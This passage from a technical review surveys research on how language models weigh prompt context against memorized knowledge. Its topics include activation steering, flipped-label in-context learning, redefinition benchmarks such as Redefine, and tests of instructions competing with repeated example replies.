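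The first half of the network could still influence the choice, because the logit lens detects information only in the form that the last layer uses and is less reliable in early layers. A model could select a source in the middle of the network and retrieve the answer later.

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to follow an instruction either to ignore a false statement in the prompt or to rely on it. They then inserted attention outputs from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Replacing the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. But the model gave the answer from the prompt a low probability until after layer 24 of its 32 layers. The middle layers apparently carry the choice of source, and later layers use it to select the answer.

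A late separation also appears when both conflicting answers come from the weights. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained models on pairs of invented biographies that gave the same person different universities or employers, and compared these models with versions trained on only one biography per person. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, both versions grew steadily more confident until about layer 40, after which the one trained on contradictory facts became uncertain. The researchers found no evidence of a single circuit that handles all such conflicts.

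### A direction that acts like a switch

Minder and colleagues also looked for a single direction in the residual stream that represents the choice between prompt and memory. They trained a unit vector u at layer 16 so that exchanging the component along u between two runs would also exchange the answers. They could then remove the instruction from the prompt and set that component by hand:

new h = h − (u · h)u + c × u

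Here h is the residual stream at the last token. The first two terms remove h's component along u, and the last term replaces it with a chosen value, c. Everything at right angles to u stays the same. Setting c to 6 makes the model follow the prompt, and setting it to −6 makes it answer from memory.

They counted a question as correct only if the model gave the in-context answer at one setting and the memorized answer at the other. The fine-tuned model got 83 percent of these pairs right, compared with 95 percent when given written instructions instead. With the same direction, the ordinary post-trained model got 73 percent right, so the extra fine-tuning had not created the direction. In the base model, the direction failed completely when the prompt contained no demonstrations but worked well with ten. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma and Mistral models. *Which Knowledge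 Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) reported a direction that works across several kinds of conflict. That direction comes from the difference between a model's average internal vectors on prompts with and without a conflict.

These results are the best evidence for something like a single switch, though it is a signal in the residual stream rather than an attention head. The signal can't contain the answers, because the same two settings work for every country. Later components have to find "London" in the prompt or recall "Warsaw", and which heads do this may depend on the subject and the wording. That would explain why one direction can work across many facts when one head can't.

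It is less clear whether models use this signal when nobody tells them which source to trust. Minder and colleagues searched for a direction that could change the answer, but such a direction may not be what normally determines the answer. One could test this by measuring the component along u for the prompt endings that Fouilhé and colleagues used. If "Of course" moved it towards memory and a question moved it towards the prompt, the signal would probably explain why wording matters so much.

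The direction also works better when the model can copy the in-context answer than when it has to work it out. For (5 + 1)/2, a prompt can state that the whole expression equals 7, or only that 5 + 1 equals 8, which makes the answer 4. Minder and colleagues found that models generally did better with the first kind of statement. Turning the signal towards the prompt may therefore partly turn it towards copying. In the capital swap, copying could even favour the memorized answer, because the prompt has just mentioned "Berlin".

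## Example labels with their meanings reversed

Worked examples can contradict what a model has learned without stating anything false. In the flipped-label test, the demonstrations are reviews with swapped labels, so praise for a film is labeled "negative" and a complaint is labeled "positive". The model then has to label a new review, such as "Warm, funny and beautifully acted". The memorized answer is "positive", the ordinary label for praise, while the in-context answer is "negative", the label the examples give to praise.

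Both labels appear many times in the prompt, so a model can't find the in-context answer by copying alone. It has to judge whether the review is favourable, which takes knowledge from training, and then give the label used for such reviews in the examples. This makes the test more like the capital swap than like the false statement about Poland.

### Flipped, random and meaningless labels

Flipped labels are most informative when compared with other ways of labelling the same reviews. The table shows what each one implies for a favourable review.

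| Labels in the examples | Ordinary meaning points to | Examples point to |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "positive" | "positive" |
| Random | "positive" | neither label |
| Meaningless ("foo" and "bar") | neither label | "foo" |
| Flipped | "positive" | "negative" |

Only flipped labels make the examples in the prompt conflict with what the model learned in training. Random labels test how well a model can do using the ordinary meaning of the words, and meaningless labels test whether it can learn a new labelling from examples when the labels have no prior meaning. A model that fails with "foo" and "bar" would fail with flipped labels too, even if it only weakly associated "positive" with its usual meaning.

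In 2022 Min and colleagues reported that random labels barely lowered accuracy, and concluded that models don't learn which label goes with which input from the examples. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth disputed this in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023). They gave LLaMA and Falcon models as many examples as would fit in the prompt and measured the log probability of the right label as well as accuracy. With random labels, the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, did worse on all nine tasks. Min and colleagues had used 16 examples and measured only accuracy, which hid much of the effect.

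Kossen and colleagues also made a task that no model could have seen in training. They collected private messages between two of the authors and asked models which of the two wrote each one. All but one of the models did better than guessing, so models can learn a new labelling from examples alone. The flipped-label test shows whether they still do so when the labels already mean something else.

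Researchers usually score the test against the ordinary labels, so low accuracy means the model followed the examples. A model that judges 90 percent of reviews correctly and reverses every label would score 10 percent. A score near 50 percent is hard to interpret because the model may follow the examples firmly for half the reviews or be close to undecided on all of them.

### Large and small models in 2023

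The best-known results come from *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023), which tested OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM, all long since superseded. The flipped-label experiment used six two-label tasks, including film reviews, financial news and hate speech. Each prompt had 16 examples per label, written as plain "Input" and "Output" pairs, and each task had 100 test items.

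The researchers flipped a growing share of the example labels, from none to all. The accuracy of small models stayed fairly flat and often never fell below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Large models fell far below it. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, dropped from 90.3 percent with ordinary labels to 22.5 percent with every label flipped, so it followed the examples on up to 77.5 percent of the items. (The summary that Wei and Zhou (2023) wrote for Google's research blog attributes this drop to a Codex model, code-davinci-002.)

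Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a label's meaning emerges with size, but their evidence is imperfect. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters, yet the paper counts it as "small" because it behaved like the small models, with accuracy that fell only to the level of guessing. Defining small models partly by their failure to follow flipped labels makes the conclusion somewhat circular. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so the researchers had to assume which were larger. PaLM provides the best evidence, because its three versions, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, had the same training data. PaLM's lowest accuracy with flipped labels was 31 percent.

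The effect also depended on the task. When the labels marked sentences as subjective or objective, accuracy fell in every model, including the small ones. Wei and colleagues don't know why. Perhaps a model given only inputs and outputs has a weaker learned association with "subjective" than with "positive", leaving less to override.

With "foo" and "bar" as labels, small models also lost more accuracy than large ones. Part of the size trend therefore comes from small models being worse at learning any labelling from examples, rather than from a conflict with the labels' ordinary meanings. But medium-sized models often learned the meaningless labels and failed on the flipped ones. On film reviews, text-curie-001 was 74 percentage points less accurate with flipped labels than with meaningless ones. This model could learn the pattern from the examples, but the ordinary meanings of the words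 kept it from applying it.

Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning meaningless labels but worse at following flipped ones. With the labels "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, the tuned version, beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance. Wei and colleagues infer that tuning strengthens both the ability to learn a labelling and the reliance on ordinary meaning, but strengthens the reliance more. Tuning doesn't always prevent an override, though, since text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels despite being trained to follow instructions.

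### What accuracy hides

Kossen and colleagues disagree with the claim that small models don't change their predictions. In their experiments, models with as few as 7 billion parameters also learned flipped labels to some extent. Because they measured probabilities as well as accuracy, they could detect changes too small to alter a model's answer.

Their more pessimistic result is that the models never became as confident with flipped labels as with ordinary ones. As examples accumulated, the models' uncertainty levelled off instead of continuing to fall. The table shows how much higher prediction entropy was with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, at the largest number of examples. Film reviews have two labels and news topics have four.

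| Model | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.17 | 1.00 |

On film reviews the largest model treated the two labellings almost alike, as Wei and colleagues would predict, but on news topics the gap between them grew with model size. Kossen and colleagues conclude that training has a permanent effect that examples can't overcome. That is a strong conclusion to draw from models whose prompts could hold only a few thousand tokens. It is also a conclusion about confidence, and the models often gave the flipped label, which counts as an override even when they were less sure of it.

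The order of the examples also mattered. When the prompt switched from ordinary to flipped labels halfway through, or the reverse, the models favoured whichever labelling came second, even though both had the same number of examples.

Later work also found that flipped labels take more examples to learn. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), the model needed substantially more examples to flip its labels for financial news than to adopt a persona. The paper uses a formula for belief updating to predict how often the model will flip the labels, and reports a correlation of 0.96 between prediction and behaviour on held-out data. Examples in the prompt worked very badly on a task in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), where the model has to say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point,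 answering "No" when it does. Fine-tuning worked much better.

### An override rate that can only be zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports a far more absolute result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. The paper covers eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and eight classification tasks, with one, two, four or eight examples per prompt. It concludes from the zero rate that models of this size can't flip their labels.

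The paper defines the rate as the share of answers that meet two conditions at once:

override rate = P(answer = true label and answer = flipped label)

For a favourable review, the true label is "POS" and the flipped label is "NEG". No answer can match both, so every model scores zero by definition, whether it reverses every label perfectly, ignores the examples or answers at random. We therefore can't learn anything about the models from these zeros.

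The abstract describes the rate as correctness under the flipped meanings, and the paper does measure that as "prompt alignment", the share of answers that match the flipped label. For the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B with eight examples, it was 52.6 percent on SST-2, a standard set of film reviews. The other models' shares can be calculated from their accuracy, because SST-2 has only two labels and the paper leaves out answers that match neither. The table gives these shares as percentages. The column for ordinary examples shows how often answers match the flipped label only by mistake.

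| Model | 8 ordinary examples | 1 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 8.1 | 21.5 | 33.6 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 7.5 | 13.4 | 31.4 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, post-trained | 9.3 | 23.9 | 32.0 | 44.2 |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 8.2 | 12.7 | 19.3 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0 | 7.7 | 35.3 | 47.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B, post-trained | 15.8 | 16.0 | 26.5 | 33.1 |
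| Gemma-3-4B, post-trained | 9.3 | 13.0 | 15.2 | 18.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, post-trained | 6.9 | 9.9 | 27.0 | 37.0 |

The base Llama model followed the flipped examples most of the time when it was given eight of them. Every model followed them more often with eight examples than with four, so the effect was still growing when the experiment stopped. Wei and colleagues used 32 examples for tasks with two labels, and this experiment didn't test what these models would do with that many.

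None of the models reversed its labels consistently. On news topics, where the examples shift each of the four labels along by one, the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B gave the true label 43.9 percent of the time, the shifted label 20.8 percent and another label 35.3 percent. Krishna Kumar calls such output incoherent, which is a fair description for this task. Eight examples give only about two per topic, which is very little for learning a rotation of four labels.

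The prompt also favours the ordinary labels. It opens by telling the model that it is a sentiment classifier and asking it to label the review "POS" or "NEG", and this instruction stays the same when the labels in the examples are flipped. A model that calls a favourable review "POS" is following the instruction, and may reasonably treat the examples as mistakes. The conflict is partly between the instruction and the examples, which are both in the prompt. Such wording can matter a good deal. Wei and colleagues found that their smallest Codex model became worse at learning "foo" and "bar" when the prompt introduced each item with words such as "Review" and "Sentiment". Repeating the flipped-label test without the opening instruction would show how much of the resistance comes from training.

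A model's answers can also match the flipped labels at a high rate without any override. With no examples, Gemma-3-1B's accuracy on hate speech was only 30.2 percent, so about 70 percent of its answers already matched the flipped labels, and there was no correct memorized answer for the prompt to override. After eight flipped examples, 64.1 percent of its answers matched them.

The comparison of the two Llama-3.1-8B models supports what Wei and colleagues found about instruction tuning. When given eight examples with flipped labels, the base model followed the flipped labels more often than the post-trained model did on four of the five two-label tasks. The exception was deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, where the post-trained model did poorly even with ordinary examples.

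### When every example has the same label

Liu (2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion in *In-Context Fixation*, that the labels in the examples override meaning. The main task is to label short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" as "dog" or "cat". Liu gave six base models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters) eight examples, all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12 percent or lower in every model, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the two labels were equally common in the examples.

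The largest model, Qwen3-8B, still answered correctly 42 percent of the time when seven of the eight examples had "cat" as the answer, but never when all eight did. The position of the correct examples mattered even more than their number. A single correct example just before the question raised accuracy from 0 to 100 percent, but the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect. This is an extreme form of the preference for recent examples that Kossen and colleagues observed.

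After eight answers of "cat", a model may infer that the answer is always "cat", or simply repeat the word. Neither requires it to use "cat" as a name for dogs, so these prompts don't reverse the meaning of any label. A flipped-label prompt includes both labels, so repetition favours neither, and the model has to work out which label goes with which animal. This is why the same kind of model can always follow identical labels but follow flipped ones only about half the time.

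In Liu's second experiment, the labels were a mixture of five meaningless words, "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". The models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2 percent on "dog". Liu concludes that a model treats the labels it has seen as a complete list of possible answers, and that this is inconsistent with the Bayesian account because random nonsense isn't evidence for any particular task.

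Another experiment in the same paper shows that the list isn't so strict. In a task with four possible animals, Liu removed "dog" from the examples' labels, leaving "cat", "bird" and "fish". For a description of a dog, Qwen3-8B still gave "dog" a probability of 41 percent and Llama-3.2-1B gave it 35 percent. A model can evidently extend a list of animals to one that isn't among the example labels. The nonsense words also fit the Bayesian account better than Liu allows. Eight lines that each end in a nonsense word are good evidence that the ninth will too, even if they don't show which word it will be.

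Liu also examined the models' layers. Logit lens results suggest that in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B, "dog" ranked above "cat" almost every time, even after eight examples of "cat", and that later layers reversed this. In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the attention outputs of three layers with those from a prompt with balanced labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.05 to 0.43, almost the 0.44 it had with the balanced prompt. The model therefore still had the information it needed to answer correctly, much as a false passage about a capital left the model's stored knowledge of the capital intact. Liu takes the reversal as further evidence against Bayesian inference, but the modest form of the Bayesian account covers only a model's final predictions, not how its layers produce them.

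### Models without attention

All the models discussed so far are transformers. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) includes state-space models, which have no attention heads to retrieve information from earlier tokens. These models instead compress the text so far into a fixed-size state and update it with each new token. If following flipped labels depends on attention, state-space models should fail to do it.

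The researchers compared seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets. Three were transformers, two were Mamba-family state-space models and two were hybrids. The flipped version replaced each correct label with a particular wrong one, in both the examples and the expected answers, so a high score on it means the model followed the examples. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which weight rare and common labels equally, on a scale of 0 to 100.

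| Model | Type | Ordinary, no examples | Ordinary, 32 examples | Flipped, no examples | Flipped, 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | transformer | 33.8 | 49.3 | 37.7 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | transformer | 27.7 | 38.8 | 38.5 | 46.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | transformer | 28.7 | 37.4 | 35.6 | 44.8 |
| Hymba-1.5B | hybrid | 32.9 | 39.8 | 34.6 | 42.9 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | hybrid | 34.5 | 36.2 | 34.4 | 41.6 |
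| Mamba-1.4B | state-space | 34.6 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 42.6 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | state-space | 34.1 | 34.9 | 35.8 | 41.3 |

All seven models improved by 5.5 to 9.2 points when given flipped examples. The state-space models improved nearly as much as the transformers, so attention is not necessary for picking up an unusual labelling. But the test provides little evidence about whether a prompt can override training, because the models had hardly any correct memorized answers for the examples to displace. Without any examples, six of the seven already matched the flipped labels better than the true ones, and after 32 examples, six still scored higher with flipped labels than with ordinary ones.

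Wang and colleagues also tested 17 sets of facts and word pairs that the models recalled better, including capitals and German translations. They put wrong answers in some or all of the examples but still scored the models against the right ones. With 32 correct examples, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 68.4. With 32 wrong ones it scored 5.2, well below the 24.8 it scored with no examples. When a quarter of the examples were correct, it scored 40.6. Wrong examples can evidently stop even a small model from giving facts it could otherwise recall. The scores don't show what the models answered instead.

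### Why size has opposite effects on labels and capitals

Larger models follow flipped labels more often, but when a prompt states a false capital, they tend to give the memorized one more often. So a model's reliance on its prompt can't simply rise or fall with size. Part of the difference could come from the choice of models, since the label results come mainly from 2022 models and the trend for capitals is uneven. But both trends could also be real, for several possible reasons.

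Not knowing the true capital can't fully explain why small models accept a false one. Du and colleagues tested this explanation in their study of 19 ways of phrasing a false claim, counting only facts that each model had identified correctly in both of two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models still followed the false claims less often, while the post-trained Qwen3 models followed them about equally often at every size.

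The check isn't perfect. A model that answers at random will pass both questions a quarter of the time, and small models probably answer at random more often. On the other hand, the facts a small model has actually learned tend to be the best-known ones, which are harder to override, so selecting them should make small models look more resistant than they are.

The amount of evidence in the prompt could also matter. "The capital of Poland is London" is a single unsupported claim, whereas Wei and colleagues gave 32 consistent examples. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Its prompts present a false rule and three examples that obey it, then ask a question about the real world. In one prompt, a user proposes that force is mass times final velocity divided by time, but the correct formula uses the change in velocity. For a 4-kilogram object that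 speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds, the false rule gives 24 newtons and the correct one gives 8.

The researchers measured the share of true answers among those that matched either rule. In Qwen3 base models, this share was 27.6 percent at 0.6 billion parameters and 24.1 percent at 14 billion. Li and colleagues describe this as a decline with size, but the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 27.7 and 27.5 percent, so nearly all of the decline comes from the largest model. A safer conclusion is that with three examples, larger models resisted the false rule no better than small ones, although they were much better at ordinary tasks with examples.

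The examples had more influence than the stated rule. Removing the three examples raised the share of true answers by an average of 29.8 points, while removing the rule and keeping the examples raised it by only 7.5. There is no comparison of these effects at each model size. If larger models were better at resisting the rule stated alone but worse at resisting the examples, the amount of evidence would explain much of the contradiction.

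Current models still follow false rules of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the false rule's answer to 40 percent of the questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 82 percent, and four other models fell in between. Training can change these rates as much as model size does. When Li and colleagues further trained Qwen3-14B on examples labeled with arbitrary symbols, its share of true answers fell from 24.1 to 8.3 percent. Training that included examples of rules that don't apply raised it to 36.9 percent.

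The two tests also require different skills. A model only has to repeat "London" to accept a false capital, and even very small models can do that. Larger models are little better at it, but their memorized answer is stronger. To follow flipped labels, a model has to infer a rule and apply it to a new review, which small models do poorly even when the labels are meaningless. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. A direct test would give models of several sizes both a fact and a rule to override, with the same number of examples for each. The prompt could also state the rule as an explicit definition, but models may still fail to follow it. In *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026), swapping the definitions of labels cut an instruction-tuned model's score from 0.77 to 0.17.

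*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theory in which small models rely on the few most important features of a task, while larger ones use more features and are more easily distracted by noise. This could explain why large models are more sensitive to wrong labels, but not why they are less sensitive to a wrong capital.

The Bayesian account allows both trends if a larger model holds what it learned in training more strongly and also learns more from each example. Suppose a small model starts with log odds of 4 in favour of the ordinary answer, and each contrary example lowers them by 0.1. A large model starts at 8, and each example lowers its log odds by 0.4. After one example, the large model is at 7.6 and the small one is at 3.9, so the large model is still further from switching. After 32 examples, the small model is at 0.8 and keeps the ordinary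 answer, while the large one is at −4.8 and has switched.

These numbers are invented, but two Gemma models in Krishna Kumar's experiments, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, fit the second half of the explanation. On film reviews, replacing one ordinary example with a flipped one changed either model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. With eight examples, flipping the labels lowered accuracy by 9 points in the smaller model and 30 points in the larger one. Two models are too few to establish a trend. Researchers could test whether size increases both the starting odds and the effect of each example by fitting the two separately for a whole family of models, on both labels and capitals.

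## Telling a model that one word means another

With flipped labels, a model must work out a word's new meaning from examples. A prompt can also state the new meaning directly, as in "Redefine π as 462. What is the first digit of π?" The answer is 4 if the model follows the prompt and 3 if it relies on what it memorized.

This question comes from Redefine, one of eleven winning entries in a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest and its results. Each of Redefine's 1,244 items offers one answer that fits the new meaning and one that fits the usual meaning, so guessing would score 50 percent. People who checked a sample of the items agreed with the answer key every time. In every model family, the smallest model scored above 50 percent and the largest did worse than the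 smallest. In more than half of the families, the largest scored 50 percent or below.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training. That may be right, but a small model can also succeed without understanding the redefinition. It can get "4" by copying the first digit of the number it just read. In another example, the prompt says to treat numbers as text and asks for the first digit of 998+109. The expected answer is 9, but the sum, 1,107, begins with 1. A model that can't add doesn't have to override that competing answer.

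*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested four sizes of PaLM on the same task. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefinition and question only | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| One solved item added | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| One solved item with its reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

Adding one solved item to the prompt raised the largest model's accuracy by 25 points, and accuracy no longer fell with model size. The item was picked at random from the same collection, so it can't have taught the model the new value of π. More likely it showed that the redefinition was meant to apply. PaLM is a base model, so it may not have acted on the instruction alone. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell with size among the models in the contest that were trained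 to follow instructions.

### Later models and other redefinitions

Some recent models answer nearly all of Redefine correctly. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, report scores of 99.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 95.0 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 63.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When they removed the redefinitions, the two GPT models gave the usual meaning on about 98 percent of the items. The two models therefore knew the usual meanings and overrode almost all of them when given the redefinitions.

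DeepSeek's score probably reflects these particular items more than a general inability to use definitions. Wu and Xiao also wrote 761 questions about the vocabulary of an imaginary trading desk and restaurant group, which includes familiar words with new meanings. An earlier version of the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, answered 69.9 percent correctly without the definitions and 96.6 percent with them. Real commercial contracts were harder. In these, "Trademarks" might mean only the names listed in an exhibit, and supplying the definition fixed about half of the errors.

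In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) redefined common units and 15 constants, including π and the speed of light. They found that larger models used the memorized values more often, and that changes in prompting reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Some redefinitions replace one constant with another, such as π with the golden ratio. As in the capital swap, the model then has to recall the new value, because the prompt doesn't contain it.

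Their harder questions are open to dispute. One redefines π and asks for the surface area of the Earth. If π is 500, the formula gives about 81 billion square kilometres instead of 510 million. But a model that answers 510 million may have reasoned that changing the value of a symbol doesn't make the planet larger.

Programming languages avoid this ambiguity. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) uses Python programs that swap the names of two built-in functions, such as `print`, which displays a value, and `len`, which measures length. After the swap, the correct code for printing the length of x is `len(print(x))`. The models gave a higher probability to the usual `print(len(x))`, and larger models did worse.

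*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (Wu, Court and Elsner, 2026) found the opposite trend in a translation test. The researchers gave 150 Mandarin nouns new English meanings, so that the word for "programmer", for instance, meant "apple". Nine models then translated sentences containing these nouns, using the new meaning in 75 percent of answers and the familiar one in 19 percent. In all four model families tested at two sizes, the larger model used the new meaning more often. In cases where a model gave the familiar translation without a redefinition, the overall rate of using the new meaning was still 72 percent, so most of the answers with the new meaning were real overrides.

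The translation test requires less of the model than the Python test, since the model can copy "apple" from the prompt. The models tested are also newer than those in the contest. As with flipped labels and false capitals, the effect of model size seems to depend on the test.

The rest of the prompt also affected how often models used the new meaning. They used it 86 percent of the time when the sentence suited it, for example by mentioning ripeness, and 64 percent of the time when the sentence suited the familiar meaning. Replacing "means" with "may mean" in the definition lowered the overall rate from 75 to 57 percent.

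### Reading "letter" as "mouse"

In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) studied how adding one more sentence changes the effect of a redefinition. They instructed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a post-trained model, to interpret one word as another, gave it an unfinished sentence to continue, and recorded the probability of each of the two words coming next.

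The experiment used 10 nouns, 10 verbs and 10 adjectives. Each of the 30 words can take the meaning of any of the other 29, which gives 870 ordered pairs. The running example is "mouse" and "letter", though neither word is on the list. The main results are averages over all the pairs.

Suppose the instruction is to read "letter" as "mouse", and the unfinished sentence is "The cat chased the tiny gray". Without the instruction, "mouse" has a probability of 18 percent and "letter" about 0. With it, "letter" rises to 59 percent and "mouse" falls to 2 percent. If the instruction is instead to read "mouse" as "letter", "mouse" becomes the most likely ending for "She put a stamp on the envelope and mailed the".

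This is a large change, but it isn't quite what the instruction requires. If "letter" now means a mouse, "mouse" can still mean one too, just as two ordinary words can name the same animal, so a model could follow the instruction and still write "mouse". Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that the instruction concerns interpretation, while their test measures which word the model produces.

They also tried four other wordings on 56 pairs, one of which told the model not to change how it produced the words. Even with that wording, the redefined word's average probability must have been at least 33 percent, because one of the added sentences described below lowered it by that much. The instruction evidently made the model more likely to write the redefined word, even though the prompt ruled that out.

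### One more sentence

In the second stage, the researchers put a complete sentence between the instruction and the unfinished sentence. The prompt did not connect this added sentence to the redefinition. Without a redefinition, the added sentence had little effect. For example, "The letter eats crumbs" raised the probability of "mouse" in the cat sentence by about 5 percentage points and barely changed the probability of "letter". After a redefinition, the effect depended on how the added sentence related to the redefinition.

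| Relation | Instruction | Added sentence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | Read "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | "letter" stays ahead, almost unchanged |
| Competing | Read "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | "mouse" overtakes "letter" |
| Contradicting | Read "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | "letter" overtakes "mouse" |
| Compatible | Read "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | "mouse" weakens but stays ahead |

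In the reinforcing case, the added sentence uses "letter" for something that eats crumbs, as the instruction implies. In the competing case, the added sentence calls the animal a mouse, and the model goes back to calling it that too. Using "mouse" this way doesn't strictly contradict the instruction, because the word never lost its meaning, so the reversal isn't necessarily a failure to follow the instruction.

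The result is stranger in the contradicting case, where the instruction makes "mouse" the word for a letter but the sentence uses "letter" for a mouse. "Letter" becomes the more probable ending, as if the instruction were reversed. In the compatible case, the sentence shows only that "mouse" still has its ordinary meaning. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that this makes "mouse" less specific as a name for a letter, which would explain why "mouse" becomes less probable but "letter" doesn't become more probable.

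They conclude that the model's output may depend on how the instruction and the later sentence relate. Their main evidence is that a sentence with almost no effect by itself can reverse the effect of an instruction. But the difference between the sentence's effects with and without the instruction may come partly from measuring probabilities instead of log odds. Suppose (with invented numbers) that "mouse" is normally 10,000 times as probable as "letter", and that the added sentence multiplies the odds of "mouse" over "letter" by 100. Without an instruction, the odds rise from 10,000 to 1 to a million to 1, which would hardly change the percentage. If the instruction has first made "letter" 30 times as probable as "mouse", the same sentence makes "mouse" about 3 times as probable as "letter". The sentence multiplies the odds by the same amount in both cases, which the Bayesian account allows.

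Much of the pattern would be explained more simply if the model tends to repeat the word in the added sentence. In the contradicting case, one of the alternative wordings raised the probability of "letter" by about 50 points whether the unfinished sentence would normally end in "mouse" or "letter". If the model had inferred that the two words had been swapped, it should have ended the envelope sentence with "mouse". In the competing case, the probability of "mouse" likewise rose by at least 30 points on both kinds of sentence. Repetition doesn't explain the compatible case, where the added sentence contains "mouse" but the probability of "mouse" falls.

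An unfinished sentence that suits neither word, such as "She poured the coffee into a", would help separate these explanations. A model applying the redefinition would be unlikely to complete it with "letter" or "mouse", but a model repeating words from the prompt might.

The stated duration of the redefinition had some effect on the model's predictions. When the redefinition applied "for the rest of this conversation", adding a reinforcing sentence raised the probability of the redefined word by about 15 points. When it applied "for the next sentence only", adding that sentence lowered the probability by 10 to 14 points, which makes sense because the instruction covered only the added sentence.

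All of these results come from one model, and the 870 pairs amount to far fewer than 870 independent tests because each word appears in 58 pairs and has only one unfinished sentence. Many pairs also mix parts of speech, such as "dog" and "run", so some of the added sentences are ungrammatical as well as odd.

### An instruction against a repeated pattern

A prompt can contain much more than one sentence of contrary evidence. An early test of this, in the Inverse Scaling Prize, told models to alternate between two symbols but end the sequence unexpectedly. After "A, B, A, B, A," the right answer is another A. The largest PaLM model chose it 0.1 percent of the time.

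In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) measured how many contrary examples it takes to make a model stop following an instruction. In one version, the user asks the model to answer every question with "USA". The conversation then contains a series of factual questions, each followed by the reply "EU", which the researchers wrote but presented as the model's own. The user then asks a new question, and the model writes its own answer, which can follow the instruction ("USA") or the pattern ("EU").

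They tested 13 models with between 1 and 50 contrary replies. Five versions of the test used a fixed word or phrase, and eight required full answers. In one of those eight, the instruction was to translate each question into Russian, but the replies translated it into French. The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over the twelve conversation lengths, and the smallest number of contrary replies at which they followed it half the time or less.

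| Model | Fixed phrase: followed (%) | Replies needed | Full answers: followed (%) | Replies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | more than 50 | 70 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 16 | 67 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 8 | 62 | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26 | 3 | 32 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10 | 1 | 57 | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 19 | 2 |
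| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 1 | 32 | 6 |

A single contrary reply was enough to stop four of the thirteen models from following the instruction with fixed phrases. Llama 3.3 still followed it 95 percent of the time after 50 such replies. Camassa and Shiller don't know why the Llama models are so resistant. Size doesn't explain it, since Qwen3 235B is much larger but less resistant, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma did better than the 27-billion-parameter one on fixed phrases.

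General ability didn't predict the results well either. Camassa and Shiller compared them with scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. With fixed phrases, neither correlation was significant. With full answers, the correlation was 0.35 for GPQA and 0.55 for IFBench. With only 13 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relation.

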